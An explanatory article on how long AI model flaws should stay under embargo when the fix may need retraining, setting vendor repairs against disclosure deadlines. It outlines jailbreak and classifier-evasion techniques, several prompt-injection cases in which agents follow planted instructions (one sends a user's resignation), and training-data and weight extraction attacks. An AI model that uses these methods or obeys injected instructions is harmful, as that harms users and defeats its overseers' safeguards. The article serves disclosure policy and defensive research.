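# How long to keep AI model flaws secret when the fix requires retraining

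## How private flaw reports and publication deadlines work

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw in a product privately to the people who can fix it before telling the public. The practice developed around ordinary software. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled such reports since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes a process that begins when someone finds a weakness and asks what to do about it and whom else to tell, and ends when there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell. Companies that build AI models now receive similar reports, for instance about prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards or make it reproduce text from its training data. The private period has to end at some point, but how long it should last is harder to decide when the fix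 may involve retraining the model.

### An ordinary software report

Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made image file lets an attacker take over any computer that opens it in a certain photo program. The researcher is the finder, and the company that makes the program is the vendor. CERT/CC also distinguishes the reporter, who notifies the vendor, and the deployer, who has to install the fix. The finder and the reporter are often the same person.

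Someone who finds a flaw first looks up the vendor's disclosure policy, a public page that explains where to send reports and what testing the vendor allows. The finder then sends the vendor a summary and a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the attack works. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and four partner bodies advise vendors to reply within a set time, such as two to three business days, in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The vendor's staff then check the report and judge how much danger the flaw poses to users, which helps them decide what priority to give the repair.

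Meanwhile both sides agree to keep the flaw secret, for a period called the embargo. An embargo usually has a disclosure deadline, the date on which the finder will publish whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for example, sets this deadline at 45 days after the first report. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and it negotiates other dates with vendors when it has to. Extra time added to a deadline is called an extension. Ninety days has long been the more familiar period. However, Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, will cut its own to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, as Silvanovich announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026).

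During the embargo, the vendor's engineers write and test a patch, a change to the code that removes the error. CISA and its partners recommend that the vendor show the patch to the finder, who can confirm that it stops the attack, and that the engineers search the rest of the product for the same kind of mistake. The vendor then releases the patch with an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and what users should do. The advisory normally carries a CVE identifier, the flaw's number in a shared public catalogue, which organisations can use to check whether they run an affected version. The finder often publishes a separate, more technical account.

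A patch protects users only once they install it. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* places installation last, after publication, and users need to hear of a patch before they can apply it. Some finders still withhold the technical details for a few more weeks so that users can install the patch first. Silvanovich calls the time between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap". Its length depends heavily on who runs the software. A company that runs a service on its own servers can often update most customers quickly, but people must act to update programs on their own machines, and some internet-connected devices need a physical replacement.

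An embargo binds only the people who agreed to it, not attackers or other researchers who notice the same weakness. This is why CERT/CC's staff warn in *Disclosure Timing* that every such agreement depends on events outside the parties' control. Independent discovery of the same flaw, by a friendly researcher or an attacker, is called rediscovery. This happened recently with PHP, a programming language behind many websites. OpenAI recounted in *Patch the Planet* in October 2026 that the security firm Calif found a critical flaw with the help of an OpenAI model, and that a second firm, Wiz, independently discovered and reported both of the vulnerabilities involved. PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes, while Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the flaws became public.

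When the finder cannot reach the vendor, or the flaw affects dozens of vendors, a coordinator can step in. This is a neutral body that passes reports between the parties. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its analysts first try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case. They turn away some valid reports because the flaw is minor or staff are short. If they take the case, they contact the vendor and begin planning publication. A coordinator can also advise when the finder and vendor disagree about the publication date. CERT/CC accepts several reasons for waiting longer to publish, including a vendor that is still making progress in good faith and a flaw that threatens safety-critical systems.

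### The parts of a deployed AI model

Programmers wrote the photo program's instructions, and an engineer who understands the attack can usually find the faulty lines. The core of a language model, by contrast, is its weights, often billions of numbers that no programmer chose individually.

The vendor sets the weights in stages. During the main training run, it feeds the model a huge amount of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. Most of the model's abilities come from this stage, as do any passages it has memorised. A shorter stage, called post-training, uses examples and feedback to adjust the same weights further, shaping how the model responds and what it refuses. After that, the weights of a given version normally don't change.

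The vendor builds parts around the weights that are easier to change. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. The rest is the product, which consists of the app or website, user accounts, usage limits, and tools that let the model search the web or read email. Users interact with all these parts together, so the behaviour they see can differ from that of the model alone. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a language model that can produce hate speech and runs beside a second model that detects it. The language model's documentation should list hate speech as a possible output, while the complete system's documentation can state that the system blocks it.

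An operator can respond to a flaw in a model's weights at several points in the system. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) describes a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from two widely used image-recognition models. An operator who relied on such a model to spot people could require everyone on the site to wear a uniform, or could switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is much harder to produce than a printed one. Both measures might work, but the original model would remain as easy to fool as before. A chatbot's vendor has similar choices. It can update a classifier within hours or days, while changing the weights requires more training.

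Those choices also depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the vendor's servers, so one update reaches every user. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the vendor can't recall those copies or make their owners run a safety classifier alongside them.

### What counts as a flaw

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the model's design. Intent is the model's stated purpose, including its uses and expected performance. Scope is the boundary of its operation, including the limitations its makers already admit. A broader term was necessary because the usual security term, "vulnerability", covers weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to damage a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a model is described as treating all groups alike but is biased against one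 of them, the bias may not count as a vulnerability, though the people affected and the vendor both have reason to want to know about it.

The definition must also separate flaws from ordinary mistakes, because every model makes some. Cattell and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a spam filter. A report that one unwanted email got through is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may call only for new training data. A repeatable method for getting messages past the filter is worth reporting. But some outputs are so unacceptable to the developer that a single instance counts as a flaw. In a language model, the nearest equivalent to a method for beating the spam filter is a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request.

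One difficulty is that the vendor writes the statement of intent and scope. The same output could be a flaw in Meta's Llama 2, which came with extensive documentation, but not in a bare model from the French company Mistral, which expected others to adapt it and build it into larger systems. Cattell and colleagues would even let a vendor exclude known problems that it has no intention or ability to resolve within the next year, although the length of an embargo is hardest to settle for those flaws. To check vendors' decisions, they propose an independent panel to hear appeals from finders, and a rule that brings common uses of a model into scope even if its maker never planned for them. Without something similar, a finder and a vendor can disagree about whether there is anything to fix, as well as about when to publish.

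### Two customs of publication

When AI researchers began to find such flaws in large numbers, most of them did not follow the software procedure. In a thought experiment, Spring and colleagues, several of whom worked at CERT/CC, considered what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers. They expected conflict over when to disclose flaws, because security researchers generally warned the vendor first, while machine-learning researchers worked under what they call a "zero notification paradigm", publishing attacks without first warning the people who developed or used the algorithm.

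The custom was understandable, because academics were under heavy pressure to share results quickly and widely, and often there was no obvious person to warn. CERT/CC had published a note about gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training, because an attacker can trick classifiers trained with it into giving wrong answers. No company owns gradient descent, there is no list of products that depend on it, and the problem had been public for years. CERT/CC's staff later observed in their guide that an algorithm's inventors could write another paper about the problem, but that this would not repair any deployed system.

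That excuse is much weaker when the target is one company's chatbot. Spring and colleagues considered flaws in specific trained models separately and still foresaw the same conflict, though they declined to predict how it would end. They did see one hopeful sign in OpenAI's decision to release its GPT-2 language model in stages over six months, which they counted as an attempt at coordinated disclosure. (Delaying one's own product is, of course, easier than delaying a paper about someone else's.)

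AI researchers have since partly adopted the security custom. In an example cited by Cattell and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues found an attack on ChatGPT in 2023, reported it privately to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) offers guidance to researchers who study the security of language technology. It recommends that they contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and state in the paper that they did so. For open-weight models, it recommends a best effort to alert the model's provider or the platform that hosts the files.

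Some researchers still publish without notifying vendors when they believe they have found nothing new. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' safeguards hold up over long conversations, includes successful jailbreaks of commercial models. Its author withheld the exact prompts but did not notify vendors beforehand, reasoning that the general techniques were already in the literature. This is fair up to a point, since secrecy protects little when the method is widely known, but it leaves the researcher as the sole judge of what the vendor already knows.

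Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers report flaws to no one, or to only one of the affected developers, because they lack legal protection and infrastructure for reporting. Telling only one developer is a problem because a flaw in one model often appears in others with similar training data or designs. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre describes reports that either get lost in a developer's inbox or go straight onto social media. FLARE-AI, a newer platform, lets anyone file a standard report and send it to developers or to CERT/CC, whose analysts can then contact the other affected vendors (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*).

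### The assumption behind a deadline

Even if better channels get a report to the right people, the vendor may be unable to fix the flaw by the deadline. A publication date puts useful pressure on a vendor that can finish a repair in time. It is usually reasonable to assume that vendors of ordinary software can, even if some miss the date. Spring and colleagues doubted this assumption for machine learning. They wrote in 2020 that no one knew how to fix the vulnerable algorithms or defend the trained models, so any catalogue entries would remain open "for an unknown length of time". Cattell and colleagues likewise note that a remedy may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose.

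The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classes a problem as a security vulnerability only if a specific technical fix exists and is feasible. The developer then gets traditional advance notice. The policy classes most of the problems Transluce studies in models' behaviour and safeguards as behavioural flaws instead. Yet it counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, even though the finder of a jailbreak may not know when reporting it whether a filter will be enough or the weights have to change. If the vendor has only blocked the known prompts by the deadline, or has no remedy at all, the finder has to decide whether to publish anyway or keep the flaw secret until the vendor has trained a new version.

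## What counts as a fix, and how long each kind takes

Security specialists distinguish between removing a weakness and making it harder to exploit. Spring and colleagues define a fix as a patch that removes the vulnerable code, or the retirement of the vulnerable system. A mitigation reduces the damage but leaves the code in place, as when a company filters the traffic that reaches a faulty program. By this definition, a safety classifier is a mitigation, however well it works, because the model behind it would still answer a harmful request that reached it. A root-cause fix for a trained model usually requires changing its weights.

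Vendors have repaired the software around a model within a day. A classifier update can take days or weeks, and retraining the model usually takes longer. Some flaws have no known fix. These times are rough because vendors publish few dates, and the intervals they do publish often include time spent checking the report, negotiating with others or waiting for a scheduled release.

Finders often can't tell in advance which repair a flaw will need. From May to August 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company responded to some reports by making engineering changes to the product, to some by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training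 its classifiers further, even though all the reports came from one team testing for one type of harm.

### Changing or withdrawing the product

One very fast fix involved ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer and use websites for a person. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, discovered two security vulnerabilities in it. CAISI's testers first thought the product's other protections made both useless to an attacker. They then found a way to combine the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where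 the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

This is weak evidence that a developer can repair a model in a day. The attack required both ordinary software vulnerabilities and a model that an attacker could mislead, so fixing the software would have been enough to stop it. One day also leaves little time to retrain and test a model. The agent was probably still about as easy to mislead after the fix.

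Other product repairs have taken somewhat longer. The security firm Zenity found AgentForger, an attack in which a hidden agent followed instructions emailed by an attacker and sent back the results. Zenity reported it to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June, according to SecurityWeek. On 4 August 2025, another security firm, Aurascape, reported a flaw in the temporary virtual machines behind ChatGPT's agent mode. OpenAI confirmed the problem the same day and patched it within two weeks.

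Before releasing this kind of fix, the vendor mainly has to check that the reported attack now fails and that the product still works. Users of a hosted service may not notice any change unless the vendor has to switch off a feature they relied on.

A vendor can also take the whole model offline. This counts as a fix under Spring and colleagues' definition because it retires the vulnerable system, but users lose everything the model could do for them. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found prompts that got past the model's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of the findings, the US government applied export controls on 12 June that required Anthropic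 to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

Rolling back to an earlier version is less drastic, but it only helps if that version lacks the flaw. In this case a rollback would have achieved little, because when Anthropic gave the same task to less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

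### Updating a safety classifier

If the model has to stay online and the product around it is working as designed, the vendor can train a classifier to recognise the new attack. Engineers collect examples for training and decide how suspicious a request must look before the system blocks it. They then have to test for both missed attacks and blocked harmless requests, because catching more attacks may also mean blocking more harmless requests.

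Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a vendor could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They used six published jailbreak strategies. One hides the harmful request in a cipher, another fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, and another gradually steers a conversation towards a forbidden subject. For each strategy, the researchers also prepared a variant that the defence would not see in advance, such as Morse code in place of a Caesar cipher.

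Peng and colleagues defended three models, GPT-4o and two small open-weight ones, by placing a classifier in front of each to check incoming prompts. After seeing a jailbreak strategy succeed, they had a separate language model write up to 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests. They call this step proliferation. In the most effective of the five defences they compared, they then trained the classifier further on the original jailbreaks, the imitations and harmless prompts.

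With just one example of each strategy, this method cut the success rate of the known attacks by an average of 99.6% and the success rate of the unseen variants by 93.6%. Across both groups, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the researchers trained the classifier without imitations, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

In a cruder defence, a language model wrote text patterns, much like search terms, to match the observed jailbreaks. After one example, these patterns also reduced the success of known attacks more than fifteenfold, but they did considerably worse when the attack changed form. A vendor should therefore test variants, because testing only the prompts in the finder's report might have made the two defences look similarly good.

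The experiment measured how many examples a fix needed, not how many days it took. It also assumed that the vendor would eventually notice a successful jailbreak by reviewing the model's answers. In practice, someone has to find the attack, confirm it, train the classifier and release the update without disrupting the service. Peng and colleagues say that developers need established procedures for doing this quickly. The models tested are now old, and the attack strategies were all public. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a vendor needs a large collection of attacks before it can begin.

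Later work at Anthropic measured the drawbacks of such classifiers and showed that more examples aren't always enough to fix a flaw. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and it added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then reported two ways around that design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful question through a long document, such as a program, and ask the model to reassemble it. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by referring to chemical reagents as food flavourings. The answer classifier checked the answer without the prompt, so it could miss a disguise that made sense only when the two were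 read together.

Cunningham and colleagues redesigned the system around a classifier that reads each answer together with the prompt. More training examples would not have given the old classifier that context. Testers looked for attacks that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, so the rate roughly halved. That comparison is based on few successful attacks, and the new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

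To reduce the computing power required, the developers added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier. The final system includes a linear probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity as the model writes. This system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the redesigned classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's answers. Expert testers had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort. The accounts of the old and new systems appeared a year apart. That gap doesn't measure the repair time, but it does suggest that "updating the classifier" can involve very different amounts of work.

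The Fable 5 repair was narrower. After suspending the model, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic restored general access on 1 July.

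The model was therefore unavailable for 19 days, but not only because of the repair. Anthropic, Amazon and the government also reviewed the evidence in that time, and Anthropic could not reopen access to everyone until the government lifted its controls on 30 June. If work on the classifier began when the order arrived, it took less than three weeks, perhaps much less. Anthropic also had an unusually strong reason to hurry because its newest model was offline.

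The new classifier that repaired the flaw also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still be some way from anything dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon technique fell within this safety margin and produced only routine defensive work. If so, the repair made the service a little worse for programmers in order to block something that many other models would do anyway.

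Vendors may also have to repeat these repairs. During UK AISI's tests, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after each round and the institute attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week, which suggests that OpenAI responded fairly quickly to individual findings, but the whole process took about three months. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past all the safeguards at once.

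### Retraining the model

A classifier does not change how the model itself tends to respond. To change that, a vendor can resume post-training with examples of the attack and the desired response. This may also change the model's other behaviour, because the same weights produce all its answers. The vendor therefore has to retest ordinary tasks and other safeguards, and customers may find that prompts they relied on give different results.

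OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such an update to the agent in its Atlas browser. Prompt injection means planting instructions in web pages, emails or other content so that an AI agent follows them. OpenAI trained a language model to invent these attacks. The model could write an injection, test in a simulation how the browser agent would respond, and revise the attack before trying it for real. In one case it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

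OpenAI trained the agent against the attacks that still worked, and by 22 December 2025 it had released the new version to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI did not say when the attacks were discovered, so we don't know how long the fix took. The case still shows that a developer can change the weights without waiting for an entirely new model. OpenAI says it continuously trains updated versions of the agent this way.

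An older example is a flaw in Face ID, Apple's system for unlocking an iPhone by recognising the owner's face. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019) lists the flaw, CVE-2019-8760, which could let someone unlock a phone with a three-dimensional model of the owner's head. Apple reported that it had addressed the problem by "improving Face ID machine learning models". It released the fix in iOS 13 on 19 September 2019. Because Face ID runs on the phone, the fix protected owners only after they installed the new operating system.

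How long Apple took is harder to establish. Apple credits the discovery to Wish Wu, a researcher at the Chinese company Ant Financial. In early January 2019 Wu told Reuters he had withdrawn a conference talk on defeating Face ID at his employer's request, according to 9to5Mac's *Cyber researcher cancels Black Hat conference appearance claiming to 'bypass Face ID'* (2019). If the talk concerned the same flaw, at least eight and a half months passed before the repair. That connection is uncertain, because Wu said his method worked only on the iPhone X and only under certain conditions, and Apple has not published the date of his report. We also don't know whether the retraining was slow or Apple held a finished repair for its annual software release.

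Some flaws may require the vendor to repeat the main training run. Suppose a model has memorised private text that a training-data extraction attack can recover. Post-training may teach the model not to repeat the text, but another prompt might still bring it out. To remove it more reliably, the vendor would delete the text from the training data and train a new model from scratch. The vendor would then have to evaluate everything from basic abilities to safeguards, and users would have to move to the new model.

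This is so expensive that a vendor is unlikely to do it for one flaw. The change would probably wait for the vendor's next model, so the delay would depend on the vendor's plans as well as the length of the training run. The Atlas and Face ID repairs are poor guides to this delay because Atlas received further training on top of an existing model, and Face ID does a much narrower job than a large language model.

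### Flaws with no known fix

Even a new training run may leave the underlying problem in place. CERT/CC's note VU#425163, published on 19 March 2020, describes a weakness in neural networks trained with gradient descent. An attacker can make a small change to an input so that the network gives it a different label of the attacker's choice. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, finding such a change took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time. An attacker could control what a speech-recognition system transcribed, or wear specially made glasses to pass as someone else. In a 2019 test on a closed road, researchers used stickers on the road surface to make a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes.

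CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended ordinary security measures around the model and adversarial training, which means including deceptive inputs in the training data. Adversarial training makes attacks much harder but cannot guarantee to stop them all. CERT/CC also warned that some other defences, such as processing the data before the model receives it, fail once the attacker knows about them.

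OpenAI used adversarial training on the Atlas agent too, and it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". So even a change to the weights can only mitigate some flaws. It may stop the attacks the vendor has found, and many similar ones, without removing the broader weakness. An embargo that lasted until that weakness was gone might never end. CERT/CC published its note without a solution.

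### The dispute over how long jailbreak fixes take

Google and some of its critics disagree about jailbreaks partly because they have different fixes in mind. Google's bounty programme for AI flaws pays up to $20,000 but excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* explains. Google wants people to report these through the feedback buttons in its products instead. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* says this feedback includes details, such as the model version, that its safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out long-term safety training across the whole model. The company has also said that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

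Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They argue that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, and that companies can usually implement a fix once they know about a jailbreak. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.

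The Rapid Response experiment supports them, at least for the strategies it covered. So does the Fable 5 classifier, which took under three weeks even if we count the whole suspension. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Blocking one jailbreak does little for the general resistance of a model with so many others. Google is probably right that improving general resistance will take a long time.

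The length of an embargo, though, should usually depend on how soon the vendor can protect people from the reported flaw. Google's argument explains why it can't promise to prevent all jailbreaks soon, but it is a much weaker reason to expect each one to take months to block. Better figures would help, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would publish how long each model's developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks. They say that developers now decide on their own when to update their safeguards, and that even FAR.AI has no guarantee that developers will act on a finding.

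### Whether a 99% filter is enough

On a hosted service, a filter that stops 99% of attempts to use a reported jailbreak can be enough to end the embargo, even if the vendor has not changed the model. Spring and colleagues point out that security professionals regularly use mitigations when a fix is unavailable or impractical. For example, they advise companies to make SMB, a file-sharing system, reachable only from a trusted local network. This makes SMB's vulnerabilities harder to reach but does not remove them. Coordinated disclosure, as Spring and colleagues define it, includes telling the public about mitigations.

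A filter that blocks 99% of attempts protects less on a service that lets attackers keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that blocks a prompt once will probably block it again, and the vendor can ban people who keep triggering it. By the end of UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards, developing a universal jailbreak triggered many warnings. OpenAI had disabled account bans so that the testers could continue, and it says its monitoring would probably have caught an ordinary attacker doing the same thing.

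The vendor's 99% figure also depends on which attempts it counted. Once the finder publishes, other people will adapt the method, and the filter may do worse against their versions. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, variants of a known attack got through far more often than the original. If the vendor has tried only the prompts in the finder's report, the figure may not hold for long after publication. A finder could therefore ask the vendor to test the filter on variants that it did not use in training.

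Whether the remaining 1% failure rate is acceptable also depends on what an attacker gets from it. It might be acceptable for a jailbreak that produces insults, but not for one that produces usable instructions for a nerve agent. Peng and colleagues caution that quick repairs may be inadequate when a single answer could cause substantial harm. Anthropic expects that any information Fable 5 still gives in response to the Amazon technique will be too vague to help with a cyberattack. Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. But they warn that attackers can probably find methods that weaken the model less.

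None of this helps much with an open-weight model, since an attacker can run a downloaded copy without the filter.

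## How long past embargoes lasted, and what was fixed when they ended

Finders have published dates for only a handful of embargoes on AI flaws. Most of these lasted between six weeks and five months. By the end, vendors had usually blocked the reported attack or made it harder, but had not fixed the underlying weakness. An embargo's length is a poor guide to how hard the flaw was to repair. Two of the longest involved flaws that vendors dealt with by changing the product around the model, whereas researchers who found models reproducing their training data waited about 90 days and published while the data was still in the weights.

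### Training data that stayed in the weights

The best-documented case began on 11 July 2023, when Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind, working on attacks for an unrelated paper, noticed that an odd kind of prompt made ChatGPT behave strangely. On 31 July, his team realized that ChatGPT was reciting its training data, after finding long passages of its output in The Pile, a public collection of text. The team sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later, according to their companion post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*.

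Earlier tests had missed the leak because post-training hid it. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied the standard methods to the model behind ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), it seemed to have memorised almost nothing. The unusual prompt made the model stop responding like a chatbot and produce text like the web pages it was trained on. It then output memorised text about 150 times as often as in normal use.

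The researchers also had to show that this text was real, since language models readily generate plausible passages that are made up. They assembled about nine terabytes of public web text and looked for exact matches at least 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They recovered more than 10,000 examples with $200 of queries and estimated that a bigger budget would yield over ten times as many. Some output included real email addresses and phone numbers.

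Part of the flaw was public before the embargo began on 30 August. In early August several other researchers independently found the same behaviour, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. Like Nasr's team at first, they did not realise that the model was repeating its training data, so the embargo mainly kept that explanation secret. Anyone who had seen the posts could already produce the behaviour, and might have found the explanation by searching for the output online.

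SecurityWeek reported that the attack no longer worked when the paper came out. According to CPO Magazine, media outlets that tried to reproduce it got different output or found that the model behaved normally, and OpenAI had made no public statement. It was therefore unclear how complete the fix was.

Nasr and his colleagues did not think OpenAI could have fixed much of the problem. In their post they distinguish patching an exploit, which is a particular attack, from fixing the vulnerability that makes attacks possible. OpenAI could filter out the strange prompts or train the model to refuse them, but the memorised data would remain and another exploit might still extract it.

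The researchers published anyway, saying it was now safe to share the finding. They also wanted to warn developers not to use language models for privacy-sensitive purposes without extreme safeguards. This seems reasonable, because the known attack had stopped working and people deciding whether to trust such models with private data needed to know about the deeper problem.

Their prediction about other exploits proved correct. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two new attacks that undid a model's alignment, the training that teaches it to follow instructions harmlessly. The attacks recovered thousands of training examples from models including ChatGPT. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT many times by then, so this doesn't show whether it ever repaired the 2023 model. But it suggests that if the finders had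 agreed to stay silent until ChatGPT stopped leaking training data, they would have been silent for well over a year.

A related team has since run almost the same test on newer models. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to make four hosted models reproduce copyrighted books. They scored each attempt by the share of the book reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word passages. For the first Harry Potter novel, the best attempts recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Claude and GPT models produced the text only after a jailbreak, while the other two did so without one. Most experiments with other books recovered far less, usually 10% or under.

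The team told all four companies on 9 September 2025 that it would wait 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. When the period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. The paper appeared in January 2026.

On 29 November, Ahmed and colleagues noticed that users could no longer select Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the four models, in its vendor's app. Its withdrawal is the closest either memorisation case came to a root-cause fix. But vendors routinely retire old models, and the researchers don't claim that their report contributed to the withdrawal.

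In 2023 Nasr's team also sent drafts to the creators of all the open-weight models they had studied, including LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral. Those developers could use the warning when they trained their next models, but it could not help with copies that people had already downloaded.

### Repairs outside the model

Some of the same researchers soon found a different flaw that vendors could address without changing the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that a paying customer could work out a hosted model's final layer, a small part of its weights, from the answers to carefully chosen queries. They copied the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20 and estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

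The attack relied on two options that some vendors offered programmers, one to see the probabilities behind a model's word choices and another to adjust them. Vendors that had never let programmers adjust the probabilities, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable. Google and OpenAI responded by restricting how customers could combine the two options, which made the attack considerably more expensive but still possible.

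According to a second account by the team, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers had known the basic idea since 2020. They saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial models. They built a demonstration in November and notified vendors in December. Google changed its interface after what the team calls a standard 90-day period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper came out later that month.

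OpenAI cooperated closely. It gave permission before the researchers copied any of its weights, and it confirmed their results before they deleted the data. The researchers also agreed not to publish the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even so, a change that required no training arrived only after about 90 days. Perhaps the vendors needed that long to avoid disrupting customers who used the options, or they worked to the deadline. Either way, the length of this embargo is a poor measure of how much engineering the change required.

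EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other Office programs, took longer still. An attacker could send someone an email with hidden instructions that Copilot would read and follow, sending private data back to the attacker without the victim clicking on anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the security firm Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025 and contacted Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found more related security problems in May. Aim chose to wait for a complete repair and published on 11 June.

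Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, according to Information Security Buzz, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers had been affected. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said that five months was at the very high end for such a problem, partly because the flaw was new and it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. By comparison, OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities within one business day.

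Aim's long wait was probably worthwhile, because publishing after the April attempt would have given attackers a method that might still have worked with small changes. When Aim did publish EchoLeak, the product had been repaired but the underlying design flaw remained. Gruss said that AI agents process trusted instructions and untrusted material together, and that a lasting solution would mean redesigning either the models or the applications built on them. Nasr's team had also published with the underlying flaw still open, after a shorter delay.

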